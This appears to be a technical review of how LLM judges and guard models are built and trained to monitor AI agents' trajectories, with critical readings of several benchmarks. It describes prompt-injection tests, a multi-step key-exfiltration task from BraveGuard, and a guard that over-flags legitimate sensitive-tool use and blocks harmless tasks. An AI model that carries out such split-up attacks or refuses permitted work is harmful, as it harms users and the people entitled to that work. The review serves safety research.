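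Having experts check a judge's verdicts is cheaper than having them label runs themselves. Pisupati and colleagues built Counsel this way. Two agents worked on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and one of them also did data-analysis tasks. Three judges (one model at two levels of reasoning effort, and a second model) then examined each step, seeing only what had happened up to that point. Professional annotators reviewed the steps that a judge had flagged and labelled each flag as right, as in the right place but for a poor reason, or as one the judge should not have raised.

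This took about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer service and 30 for data analysis. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating one run on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

The three annotators all labelled an initial batch of 15 trajectories, and their agreement on it was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is a measure related to kappa that works with more than two annotators. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. After that batch, one person labelled each trajectory, and a senior annotator carried out periodic reviews.

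Counsel contains 1,131 reviewed flags from 225 trajectories. The annotators fully endorsed only 49% of them. Another 26% were in the right place but poorly explained, and 25% should not have been there. The published counts for each judge add up as follows.

| Judge | Flags | Right step | Right step and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
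| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

The abstract gives higher figures for the strongest judge than these pooled counts do, about 88% for the step and 65% for the reason. With either set of figures, a correct flag often comes with a bad explanation. Anyone who trains a judge on another model's critiques and filters them by verdict alone will therefore keep many of the bad explanations.

Qwen3 has the highest precision in the table, but the judges' recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the steps they passed. On the same tasks, Qwen3 correctly located 216 errors and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort correctly located 362. Qwen3 therefore found at most 60% of the errors, and a developer who chose it for its precision would get a judge that missed more errors than GPT-OSS-120B did.

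Two features of the design limit how useful these labels are for training a judge to detect violations. The judges had instructions to flag inefficient steps too, such as repeating a lookup unnecessarily, so an "error" in Counsel doesn't necessarily break a rule. The annotators could also see how the run ended, which the judges could not, so a flag that was reasonable at the time may have looked mistaken to them.

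### Deciding on the violation first

With fault injection, the method behind Mohammadi's refund cases, the developer knows the label before producing the faulty run. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine edits for agent trajectories in general, including a changed argument, a wrong tool, an invented tool call, a missing step and a run cut off halfway. The judge compares the edited run with the original and should prefer the original.

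This takes almost no effort, but the label is correct only if the edit makes the run worse. Removing an unnecessary step might improve it. Changing a tool's result introduces an error that the agent didn't make. An edited transcript can also be inconsistent, because the agent's later messages still respond to the original events. KC reports no results for the agent part, so it is unclear how much these problems matter in practice.

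### How CompliBench makes its violations

Yang and colleagues avoid self-contradicting transcripts by editing the rules instead. They give the agent a slightly wrong rulebook, which it follows as written. Suppose the kettle shop requires its agent to let the customer choose between a refund to her card and store credit. The pipeline might replace this rule with "offer store credit only". The agent then offers only store credit, the conversation continues naturally, and the pipeline labels the turn as a violation of the original rule.

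The full procedure has five stages:

1. **Collecting rules.** The researchers start from the guidelines of real companies, remove identifying details and use a model to expand them. Some rules apply throughout a conversation ("show empathy"), some set out the steps for one type of request, and some apply only under a condition, such as a caller asking for a human.
2. **Writing variants.** A model writes altered versions of the rules. The change must be visible in the text of the conversation, and it must be impossible to satisfy both versions at once. Replacing "at most three options" with "only two options" doesn't qualify, because an agent that offers two options still obeys the original.
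3. **Searching for variants that a judge misses.** For each variant, a model rewrites the agent's reply at the relevant point in a sample conversation. One judge compares the old and new replies to see whether the behaviour changed. Another gets the original rule and looks for a violation. The pipeline keeps the variant only if the first judge sees a change and the second sees no violation. If no variant qualifies, a model revises them with the judges' feedback, for up to three rounds.
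4. **Simulating the conversation.** The pipeline replaces 30% of the step-by-step rules with variants and, half the time, one conditional rule as well. A model plays the customer and steers towards situations in which the altered rules apply. Another model picks the rule that governs each turn, and the agent replies according to that rule.
5. **Labelling.** If the governing rule was a variant, the turn is a violation, and otherwise it is compliant. A panel of models checks that each reply follows its assigned rule, and the pipeline regenerates those that don't.

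The test set has 318 dialogues: 85 for an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. They average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The original kettle violation could not be among these violations, because skipping a warehouse lookup does not change what the agent writes to the customer.

### The trained judge against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

A judge in this test gets the conversation and the original rules. For every agent turn, it has to name the governing rule and say whether the agent broke it. The strictest measure, conversation-level accuracy, counts a conversation as correct only if the judge got both right on every turn. A judge can therefore score low even if it gets most turns right. For example, a judge that was right on 95% of turns, with independent errors, would get only about 60% of ten-turn conversations entirely right.

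Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 airline examples from the same pipeline. GPT-5 was given the correct labels and wrote the reasoning that the model learned to produce. The small model therefore learned from the labels rather than from GPT-5's verdicts, so it had a chance to outperform GPT-5 at the task. Conversation-level accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

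| Judge | Airline | Healthcare | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 51.5 | 45.7 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 47.3 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.1 | 57.1 | 51.3 |

Training improves the judge greatly, even in the two domains that the training examples didn't cover. The trained judge also beats GPT-5 in all three domains. It beats Gemini 3 Pro only on airline dialogues, by 2.4 points, or about two conversations out of 85, and loses to it by more than 11 points in both healthcare and insurance. Gemini also caught a larger share of the violations in every domain, between 91% and 95%, compared with 87% to 89% for the small judge. The paper's claim that the trained judge "outperforms leading LLMs" is therefore too broad. A company that handles airline calls might reasonably prefer the small model because it is cheap to run, but an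 insurer that chose it would lose a lot of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes by hand and found that the most common was matching a turn to the wrong rule, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of those on violations. Often the altered behaviour resembled a different stage of the workflow, so GPT-5 compared it with that stage's rule and found nothing wrong. Finding the right rule is therefore part of detecting a violation, which is a reason to include the rule in the training labels.

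### Are labels by construction always right?

The labels in CompliBench depend on each variant being incompatible with the rule it replaces. One published example suggests that some variants are not. The original rule required the agent to transfer a caller with a damaged wheelchair "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent began taking the details of the claim itself. GPT-5 classified this as a claims workflow and passed the turn. The benchmark counts this as a missed violation because no transfer took place, but GPT-5's classification seems defensible.

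The search for difficult variants may make such cases more common. It keeps replies in which a judge detects no violation, whether the violation is subtle or there isn't one. The other judge offers little protection, because it checks only that the behaviour changed, and behaviour can change without breaking the rule.

A human expert reviewed 100 cases from the search and agreed with the violation-seeking judge on 84. But if the expert agreed with that judge on a variant the pipeline kept, then the expert saw no violation either, and the label was wrong. The reported figure doesn't separate kept variants from rejected ones, so we can't tell from it how many labels are correct. A more useful measure would be the share of kept variants in which an expert who is given only the original rule finds a violation.

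Injected violations also affect later turns. In one healthcare dialogue, an altered rule led the agent to announce that it would send all links through the call. Later it offered to send an upload link to "this call channel", although the original rule required it to use the customer's selected channel. The benchmark labels the later turn as compliant because the earlier change had made the call the only channel, and it counts GPT-5 as wrong for flagging the turn. But GPT-5 had only the original rules, under which the earlier change was a breach. A labeller could reasonably defend either verdict.

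### Do injected violations resemble natural ones?

CompliBench's violations are somewhat realistic. The rules come from real companies, and the agent's replies are fluent and consistent because it is following the instructions it was given. An agent with an outdated version of the company's policy would behave in much the same way.

Most natural violations probably occur when an agent has the right rule but fails to follow it, for example because it forgets the rule after 30 turns, gives in to an insistent customer, or misreads a date. Such lapses may leave traces that an agent obeying an altered rule doesn't produce, such as an apology, a contradiction, or a rule quoted correctly and then ignored. A judge trained only on injected violations gets no practice with these traces. Violations are also far more common in the simulated conversations than in ordinary ones, because the simulated customer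 steers towards the altered rules. The pipeline keeps only violations that one judge missed, so it yields few blatant ones, although a company would want a judge to catch those first.

High plausibility ratings don't show that synthetic trajectories are typical of real ones. Li and colleagues asked three graduate students to rate the realism of the synthetic trajectories in ATBench, and the average was 4.09 out of 5, but the raters did not compare them with real trajectories. The users' requests scored lowest by a small margin, probably because generated users put all the background into one message.

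It would help to compare recall on injected violations with recall on natural violations of the same rules, but Yang and colleagues tested their judge only on dialogues from their own pipeline. A company with logs could measure recall on natural violations at a moderate cost by having two experts label the violations in a few hundred real conversations from scratch, then checking how many of those violations the judge also flags.

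## How is a model fine-tuned into a judge?

To train on a labelled run, the developer first turns it into two pieces of text: an input, which the judge will read, and a target, which it should learn to write. For the kettle run they could contain the following:

- Rules (input): "Confirm that the warehouse has received a returned item before paying a refund."
- Trajectory (input): the customer's request, the two lookups, the €40 refund and the closing message, each with a step number.
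- Output format (input): an instruction to write a short analysis, then "safe" or "unsafe", then the number of the first unsafe step.
- Judgment (target): "The agent paid at step 4 without calling the tool that shows whether the parcel has arrived. Unsafe. Step 4."

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a judge with 4 billion parameters and ask it for a few sentences of analysis before its verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so the analysis can only affect the verdict if it comes first. In *RePolicy*'s tests, the first version of AgentDoG gave a one-word verdict, which is faster but leaves a reviewer no analysis to check.

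Each run also has to fit within the model's input limit. An average ATBench run takes about 3,950 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the training inputs in *RePolicy* could have up to 12,288, so longer runs have to be shortened. The same team shortened runs for guard models with tighter limits by keeping the beginning and the end and cutting the middle. That preserves the request and the outcome, but a skipped check often falls in the middle. A developer who shortens training runs this way should check that the labelled step is still there. Otherwise the judge learns to write "unsafe" about a run that shows nothing wrong.

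### The loss, and which words it covers

Call the input x and the target y, made up of the tokens y_1 to y_n. The supervised loss is the negative log-probability of the target given the input:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | x) = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here θ stands for the model's weights. If the target were just the word "unsafe" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss would be −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raised the probability to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.11.

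When the target includes an analysis, most of the training loss comes from the explanation rather than the verdict. StepGuard writes about 195 tokens per check, and roughly one in 200 is the verdict. Training on the explanation still helps the judge reach a verdict, because after "the agent paid without calling the warehouse tool" the word "unsafe" is almost certain. But if the explanations in the training data are bad, the judge mostly learns to reproduce their flaws.

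In practice the developer joins the input and the target into one sequence z and has to decide which tokens count. A mask does this, with m_t set to 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for the rest:

L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t log p_θ(z_t | z_1 … z_(t−1)) / Σ_t m_t

When the input is masked, the model reads the kettle run but isn't trained to write it. Without the mask, about 95% of the loss would come from the run itself, assuming an average ATBench run and a 195-token judgment. The model would mainly learn to continue agents' runs, including the step where the agent pays €40 without checking. That wastes training and makes the judge more like the agents it should assess. *RePolicy* applies the loss only to the judge's two messages, one that picks a policy and one that gives the judgment.

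Even with masking, the judge can still learn to treat the habits of the agents in its training data as signs of good or bad conduct, because training adjusts its weights to predict the verdict from features of the trajectory.

### Copying a teacher's correct judgments

Somebody has to write the analysis in the target, and usually it is a teacher model. Singh and colleagues describe the common recipe. The teacher judges each labelled run, the developer uses the reference labels to sort its judgments into correct and incorrect ones, and the new judge trains on the correct ones. Write ℓ for the reference label and v(y) for the verdict in judgment y. The loss is then the supervised loss over a filtered set:

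L_SFT(θ) = average of −log p_θ(y | x) over the teacher's judgments with v(y) = ℓ

This filtering requires labelled runs and a teacher that is right reasonably often. Because the filter checks only the verdict, it keeps correct judgments with bad explanations, which were common in Counsel. It also removes more of the hard runs from the training set, because the teacher misjudges them more often.

Zheng and colleagues avoided that loss by giving the teacher model, GPT-5.4, the safety label and risk category of each run. GPT-5.4 then wrote an analysis, and the team discarded responses that contradicted the labels. CompliBench's small judge learned from GPT-5 in much the same way. Hard runs are more likely to stay in the training data with this method, but a teacher given the answer can write a plausible justification for almost any label, including a wrong one.

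### Learning from incorrect judgments

Filtered distillation throws away the teacher's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them. Each training example contains one run and two judgments of it, a correct one y⁺ and an incorrect one y⁻, and the loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β ( log (p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)) ) )

where p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the outer bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the correct judgment and halves that of the incorrect one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

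For the kettle run, y⁻ might be "The customer received the right amount and the reply was accurate. Safe." A judge trained only on good judgments never gets an explicit signal that this reasoning is wrong. DPO directly lowers the probability that the judge produces it.

The method needs at least one correct and one incorrect judgment of the same run, so runs that the teacher always judges correctly, or always incorrectly, can't be used unless the missing judgment comes from another source. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall while the correct judgment becomes less likely, as long as the incorrect one loses probability faster. Adding the supervised loss on y⁺ counteracts this, and Singh and colleagues tested the combination as one of three common recipes.

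### Rewarding a correct verdict

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgments instead of copying a teacher's, and training maximises the expected reward:

J(θ) = E( R(y) ), where y is a judgment sampled from p_θ(· | x), and R(y) = 1 if v(y) = ℓ and 0 otherwise

Both *RePolicy* and Zheng and colleagues use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes G judgments of the same run, and each gets an advantage, which measures how its reward r_j compares with the others:

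A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Say the model writes eight judgments of the kettle run and six have the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. Training raises the probability of the six and lowers that of the two. The full objective is

J_GRPO(θ) = E( (1/G) Σ_j min(ρ_j A_j, clip(ρ_j, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_j) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) )

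The ratio ρ_j is the current probability of judgment j divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping this ratio limits how much one batch can change the model, and the KL term penalises drift from the starting model.

In principle, this requires only labeled runs. But if all eight verdicts on a run are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about its verdicts from that run. The starting model therefore has to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which is one reason developers usually begin with supervised training.

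A judge can also easily earn the reward with bad reasoning. One that calls the kettle run unsafe because the customer sounded suspicious gets the same reward of 1 as one that noticed the missing check. *RePolicy* acknowledges that its rewards don't verify the explanation. Zheng and colleagues reduce the reward for lucky guesses by giving half a point for the right verdict and the other half only if the judge also names the right risk category, but they still don't check the written analysis.

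### PRDJudge: from 2,147 judging runs to 911

*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained by filtered distillation and reports how many examples each filter removed. The benchmark asks coding agents to build 50 Python projects from written requirements. The judge, PRDJudge, is also an agent. For each scoring criterion, it opens files, runs commands and compares the output with the expected result. It gives 2 points for a pass, 1 if the program runs but produces the wrong result, and 0 if the program fails to run.

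The training data therefore consist of judging runs, complete with tool calls:

1. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, judged submissions from 11 coding agents, with eight randomly chosen submissions per agent. This produced 2,147 judging runs.
2. Two people scored each criterion independently, and a third settled disagreements. Fu and colleagues kept the 1,742 runs in which the teacher's score matched the human score exactly.
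3. A set of rules removed runs that were too long or contained invalid tool calls, which left 911.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on these runs once through, using low-rank adaptation.

Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. With a rank of 16, as here, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training therefore takes much less memory, and the developer can store the judge as a small add-on to the base model.

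Before training, the model's scores matched the human scores on 70.5% of 513 criteria for the 11 agents in the training data and on 55.5% of 605 criteria for other agents. After training, they matched on 91.8% and 92.7%. The human benchmark was 95.8%. Claude-4.5, GPT-5.2 and the teacher model all scored between 89% and 91% on the agents in the training data and between 87% and 89% on the others. The trained model therefore slightly outperformed its teacher, whose incorrect verdicts Fu and colleagues had removed from the training set.

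Better judgement may account for only part of the gain. The untrained model often failed to use the tools properly. In one case it repeated the command to finish about 170 times and used 347 messages for a check that PRDJudge completed in nine. Over the whole comparison it made 7,035 tool calls, against PRDJudge's 2,972. It was also inconsistent, giving the same score in all three repeated attempts only 71% of the time, compared with 94% after training. Filtering out runs with bad tool use probably helped with both problems, though it also removed almost half of the correct examples.

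The judge's result on unfamiliar agents is impressive, but its training data may have included the same projects. If Fu and colleagues drew each agent's eight submissions independently from the 50 projects, about 85% of the projects would appear in the training pool. The judge could then have been trained on many of the same criteria, applied to other agents' code. This overlap is fine for PRDJudge's purpose, which is to judge a benchmark with fixed projects, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how the judge would do on a new project.

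### CODA's judge for screen tasks

*CODA* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) uses a similar recipe for an agent that operates scientific software through the screen. The judge decides from a run's screenshots whether the agent completed the task, and the agent then trains on the runs that passed. If the judge passes a failed run, the agent learns from it, so the key measure is precision, the share of runs judged successful that really were.

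Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads images as well as text, using low-rank adaptation at rank 8. They trained it on 4,700 judgments by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping only judgments that agreed with verified results. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote detailed captions for the screenshots. The figures below are in per cent.

| Judge | AgentRewardBench precision | AgentRewardBench recall | ScienceBoard precision | ScienceBoard recall |
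|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 | 83.4 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| After training | 73.5 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 80.1 |
| Four votes, all must agree | 76.1 | 79.5 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Votes, mixed image sizes and two models | 81.2 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 74.2 |

In Sun and colleagues' results, precision rose on both benchmarks after fine-tuning, while recall fell on one and stayed the same on the other. This contradicts their statement that fine-tuning "primarily improves recall".

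Training improved the judge by only 2.2 points on ScienceBoard, which covers the scientific software the judge was meant for. More than half of the runs that the trained judge accepted there were failures, partly because the agent whose runs Sun and colleagues used completes only about 13% of the benchmark's tasks. The judge and that agent were also built on the same model, which might have made the judge more lenient. Asking the judge several times and accepting a run only when every verdict was positive raised precision far more than training did, though it took extra computation and rejected some successful runs. A developer in this position should try this kind of voting before collecting thousands of judgments.

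### Rules in the input or in the weights

PRDJudge receives the criterion for each verdict as part of its input. A developer could instead leave the criteria out and let the model infer them from the labels. After training on enough labelled kettle runs, it would learn that refunds without a warehouse check are unsafe. The shorter inputs would make the judge cheaper to run. But if the shop later decided to pay refunds under €50 immediately, the judge would keep flagging them until somebody relabelled the data and retrained it.

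Putting the rules in the input solves this only if the judge uses them. If every training example contains the same rulebook, the rulebook doesn't help predict the label, and the model can learn to ignore it.

*RePolicy* trains a 4B judge to choose the rules as well. The judge reads the trajectory and a list of short descriptions of policies, requests up to five policies, receives their full text and then gives an explanation and a verdict. Supervised training covers both decisions. With p⁺ for the right policy, c for its text and r for the explanation, the loss for one run is

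L(θ) = −log p_θ(p⁺ | trajectory, list) − log p_θ(r, ℓ | trajectory, list, p⁺, c)

Each list has 15 to 35 policies, including at least two invented decoys. The policies are in random order and have new identifiers, so the judge can't memorise that refunds are "Policy 7". The developers first used supervised training on 5,000 examples, then applied GRPO to 14,425 more. The reward was 0.6 for the right verdict, 0.3 for requesting the right policy and 0.1 for correct formatting.

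During this stage, the share of runs in which the judge requested the right policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%, and the average number of policies it requested rose from 1.9 to 3.2. Some of the improvement may come from requesting more policies, since the reward requires the right policy to be among those requested and doesn't penalize extra ones. But the judge chose decoys less than 1% of the time, so it wasn't requesting policies indiscriminately.

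The judge's average F1 on six benchmarks was 88.2, compared with 58.5 for the untrained model and 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 19 other systems. These averages are inflated because nearly three quarters of the test runs are unsafe, and one benchmark contains no safe runs. A judge that flagged every run as unsafe would average 79.8, and only three of the 19 other systems beat that. On OpenAgentSafety, it would score 79.1, which none of the tested systems reached. The general models also did not receive the policies. DynaGuard, a guard model of the same size that did receive them, scored 76.5.

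On a validation set of 500 runs from the developers' own pipeline, the finished judge wrongly flagged 3.0% and missed 6.8%, so it can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, at least when they resemble its training data.

When the developers removed the policy-selection step and trained with GRPO as before, the average F1 was 85.8, which is 2.3 points below the full judge's. The gap is evidence that choosing a policy helps, but it doesn't measure the difference between giving a judge the rules in its input and training them into its weights. Each trajectory in the training data has one fixed label whichever policies are listed, so even the full judge could often get the verdict right from the trajectory alone. A cleaner experiment would train two judges on the same trajectories, one with the rules in its input and one without, then reverse a rule and count how many verdicts change.

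### Whole runs or single steps

One label for the whole kettle run gives one training example. Labeling each of its five steps gives five, because each step can be a separate example, with everything before it as context. Four have the target "safe", and the one that ends with the proposed refund has the target "unsafe".

Zheng and colleagues generate the training data with a pipeline that plans an unsafe run around one risky step. The pipeline then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it recognises the danger and completes the task safely. Since all three versions share the same history, the judge has to look at what the agent does next to tell them apart. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the judge doesn't learn to treat a payment tool as a sign of danger.

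The training set contains 7,000 examples, half of them single steps and half whole trajectories. With the number of examples held equal, adding step labels raised average accuracy on three whole-trajectory benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%, and F1 from 82.0 to 83.4. Step labels therefore seem to help even when the judge assesses only whole trajectories.

However, the difference is small enough that the experiment needs repeating. In another experiment, the team retrained a supervised-only version without 186 of its 3,000 examples, and accuracy on individual benchmarks changed by 2.4 to 3.2 points, mostly upwards. An average over three benchmarks should vary less than that, but Zheng and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. The harmless runs with the same tools had a larger effect, raising F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on a benchmark of harmful requests.

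After supervised training, the judge flagged too many safe cases as unsafe. It classified 91% of the unsafe cases correctly but only 69% of the safe ones. The team therefore changed GRPO to give more weight to whichever class the judge got wrong more often. For example, if accuracy is 0.7 on safe cases and 0.9 on unsafe ones, and the target is equal accuracy, the modified GRPO multiplies the advantages for safe cases by about 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4. The last column of the table gives the judge's accuracy on 100 hand-checked runs of NVIDIA's AI-Q agent.

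| Training | Safe cases right (%) | Unsafe cases right (%) | All cases right (%) | AI-Q runs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 67 |
| With standard GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | 81.5 | 75 |
| With balanced GRPO | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.2 | 82 |

On the main benchmarks, reinforcement learning mostly reduced false flags while increasing missed violations, and it improved overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. It also added little in *RePolicy*, where supervised training raised the average F1 by 28.5 points and GRPO raised it by another 1.2. The AI-Q runs suggest that reinforcement learning may matter more on unfamiliar data. The gain from standard to balanced GRPO is only seven runs out of 100 and could be chance, but the gain of 15 over supervised training alone is less likely to be. The entire training took only eight GPU-hours, so trying reinforcement learning requires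 little compute.

The finished judge averaged 83.0% on the whole-trajectory benchmarks, the same as GPT-5.4, and 84.8% on single steps, where GPT-5.4 averaged 81.3%. These scores can't be compared with those in *RePolicy*, because GPT-5.4's F1 on ATBench is 96.8 in one paper and 69.8 in the other. The prompts or test runs must have differed considerably.

Zheng and colleagues also let the judge block an agent's tool calls before they ran. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against instructions hidden in the data they read, successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and completed tasks fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Task completion fell most on AgentHarm, where users directly ask for harmful things. The score for harmful behaviour dropped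 from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also dropped, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

The team's review of all 575 errors on the static benchmarks points to the likely cause. Of the 307 false flags, 44% concerned legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and another 26% concerned suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely. The training data included examples of both, but evidently too few to prevent these errors.

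## Does a judge trained on some agents work on others?

When a company switches its refund agent to a newer model, a judge trained on the old version will usually still work, but less well. In the most careful experiment on this question, judges trained on older models' answers kept most of the benefit of their training when assessing newer models, but scored several points below judges trained on the newer models' answers. The loss can be much larger if the developer also uses the judge's score to train the agent, because training pushes the agent towards outputs that the judge overrates.

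### Older judges and newer models

Singh and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question from nine open models. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, the models fell into two groups. Four weak models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, were right 17–26% of the time, while five strong models, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, were right 42–50% of the time. The same two groups appeared on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. The strong models are generally newer, so the weak group represents the models that exist when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group represents those that come later.

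Each test item contains a question and two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. The judge sees the answers in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right one both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with each of three recipes: supervised training on GPT-4o's correct judgments, DPO, and the two losses together. For each model and recipe, they trained one judge on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers. The table gives the judges' percentage accuracy on unseen maths questions before training and after training with both losses.

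| Base model | Untrained, weak answers | Untrained, strong answers | Trained on weak, weak answers | Trained on weak, strong answers | Trained on strong, weak answers | Trained on strong, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

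The paper defines five measures from such figures. A_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy on strong answers of a judge trained on weak answers, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The values here are for Mistral-24B.

- FutureProof = A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak), the change when an old judge moves to new answers: 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2.
- RefreshAdvantage = A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak), the gain on new answers from retraining: 71.1 − 65.2 = 5.9.
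- BackCompatibility = A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak), the effect on old answers of replacing the old judge with the new one: 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9.
- CompatibilityShift = A_weak(J_strong) − A_strong(J_strong), the change when the new judge moves to old answers: 68.5 − 71.1 = −2.6.
- QuestionGen is the accuracy on unseen questions minus the accuracy on new answers to questions from the training set. For the judge trained on strong answers it is 71.1 − 81.3 = −10.2.

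On DeepScaleR, all nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained models also did worse on strong models' answers, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Singh and colleagues interpret the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalise, but strong models' answers are probably harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are more convincing. FutureProof therefore doesn't show that training on weak models' answers did any harm.

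RefreshAdvantage is better evidence, because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in all nine cases on DeepScaleR, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points, but never exceeded 2 points with supervised training alone. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6 to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its results table lists 4.4 for that judge and 7.6 for Ministral-8B with both losses.) The judges trained on strong answers also did better on strong answers than on weak ones in eight of nine cases, whereas the untrained models did better on weak ones. This suggests that judges become fitted to the models whose answers they are trained on.

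The judges are only fairly loosely fitted to the models they were trained on, though. With both losses, training the three judges on weak answers produced 76% to 87% of the improvement on strong answers that training on strong answers did. On MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained only two of the base models, retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. The gains may overstate the benefit of retraining, because the same models supplied the strong answers for both training and testing. A developer who retrains on one new model and then assesses another might gain less.

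On DeepScaleR, the retrained judges did about as well as the old judges on older answers from weak models, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge instead of keeping it for older agents.

### Updating a judge, and giving it new questions

Retraining a judge from scratch takes longer than updating an existing one, so Singh and colleagues further trained the DPO judges that had learned from weak maths answers, this time on strong ones. In their results table, all three updated judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points behind judges trained on strong answers from the start when tested on unseen questions. This contradicts their statement that the advantage of starting again almost disappeared for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. Only the Llama judge improved much over its old version, by 3.3 points. The update lasted about 1,000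 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge, so a longer update might have done better.

New questions caused a larger loss than new models. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points, while the difference for untrained models was at most 1.7 points. A judge evidently learns something about the particular questions it trains on, such as their answers. For a judge of agents, tasks take the place of questions. PRDJudge may have done no worse on unfamiliar coding agents because it had probably trained on many of the same projects.

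The study has two limits as evidence about judging agents. Its judges compared answers to questions and never read a trajectory, where the evidence may be one missing tool call out of 40. Both answers in each pair also came from the same model, so the results can't show whether a judge favours one model over another.

### Runs by four different models

In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on runs by OpenClaw, an agent program that operates files, a terminal and a browser and can use different language models. They collected 110 papers on attacks against agents, sorted the threats into 28 risk categories and 32 attack methods, and generated 7,308 tasks from them. A typical task splits a theft into requests that look routine. The user asks for a list of configuration files for an audit, then for a script that reads them along with the private keys, then for an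 encoded copy, and finally asks the agent to send the copy to an outside address. OpenClaw attempted the tasks, and each complete run was labeled safe or unsafe. The pipeline then generated new tasks based on the guards' mistakes on held-out runs.

The test used another set of harmful tasks, AgentHazard-Strongest, and ran each of four models in turn inside OpenClaw. The table shows the average, in per cent, for the three guards that Feng and colleagues trained, for seven existing guard models, and for GPT-5.4 as a prompted judge. The paper doesn't report the share of unsafe runs or the specificity, but both can be calculated from its accuracy, recall and F1 figures, which are consistent with 263 runs per model.

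| Model inside OpenClaw | Unsafe runs | Existing guards, accuracy | GPT-5.4, accuracy | BraveGuard, accuracy | BraveGuard, recall | BraveGuard, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 38.8 | 74.1 | 82.4 | 90.9 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 40.6 | 73.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 33.3 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 91.5 | 67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86 | 31.8 | 80.6 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 84 |

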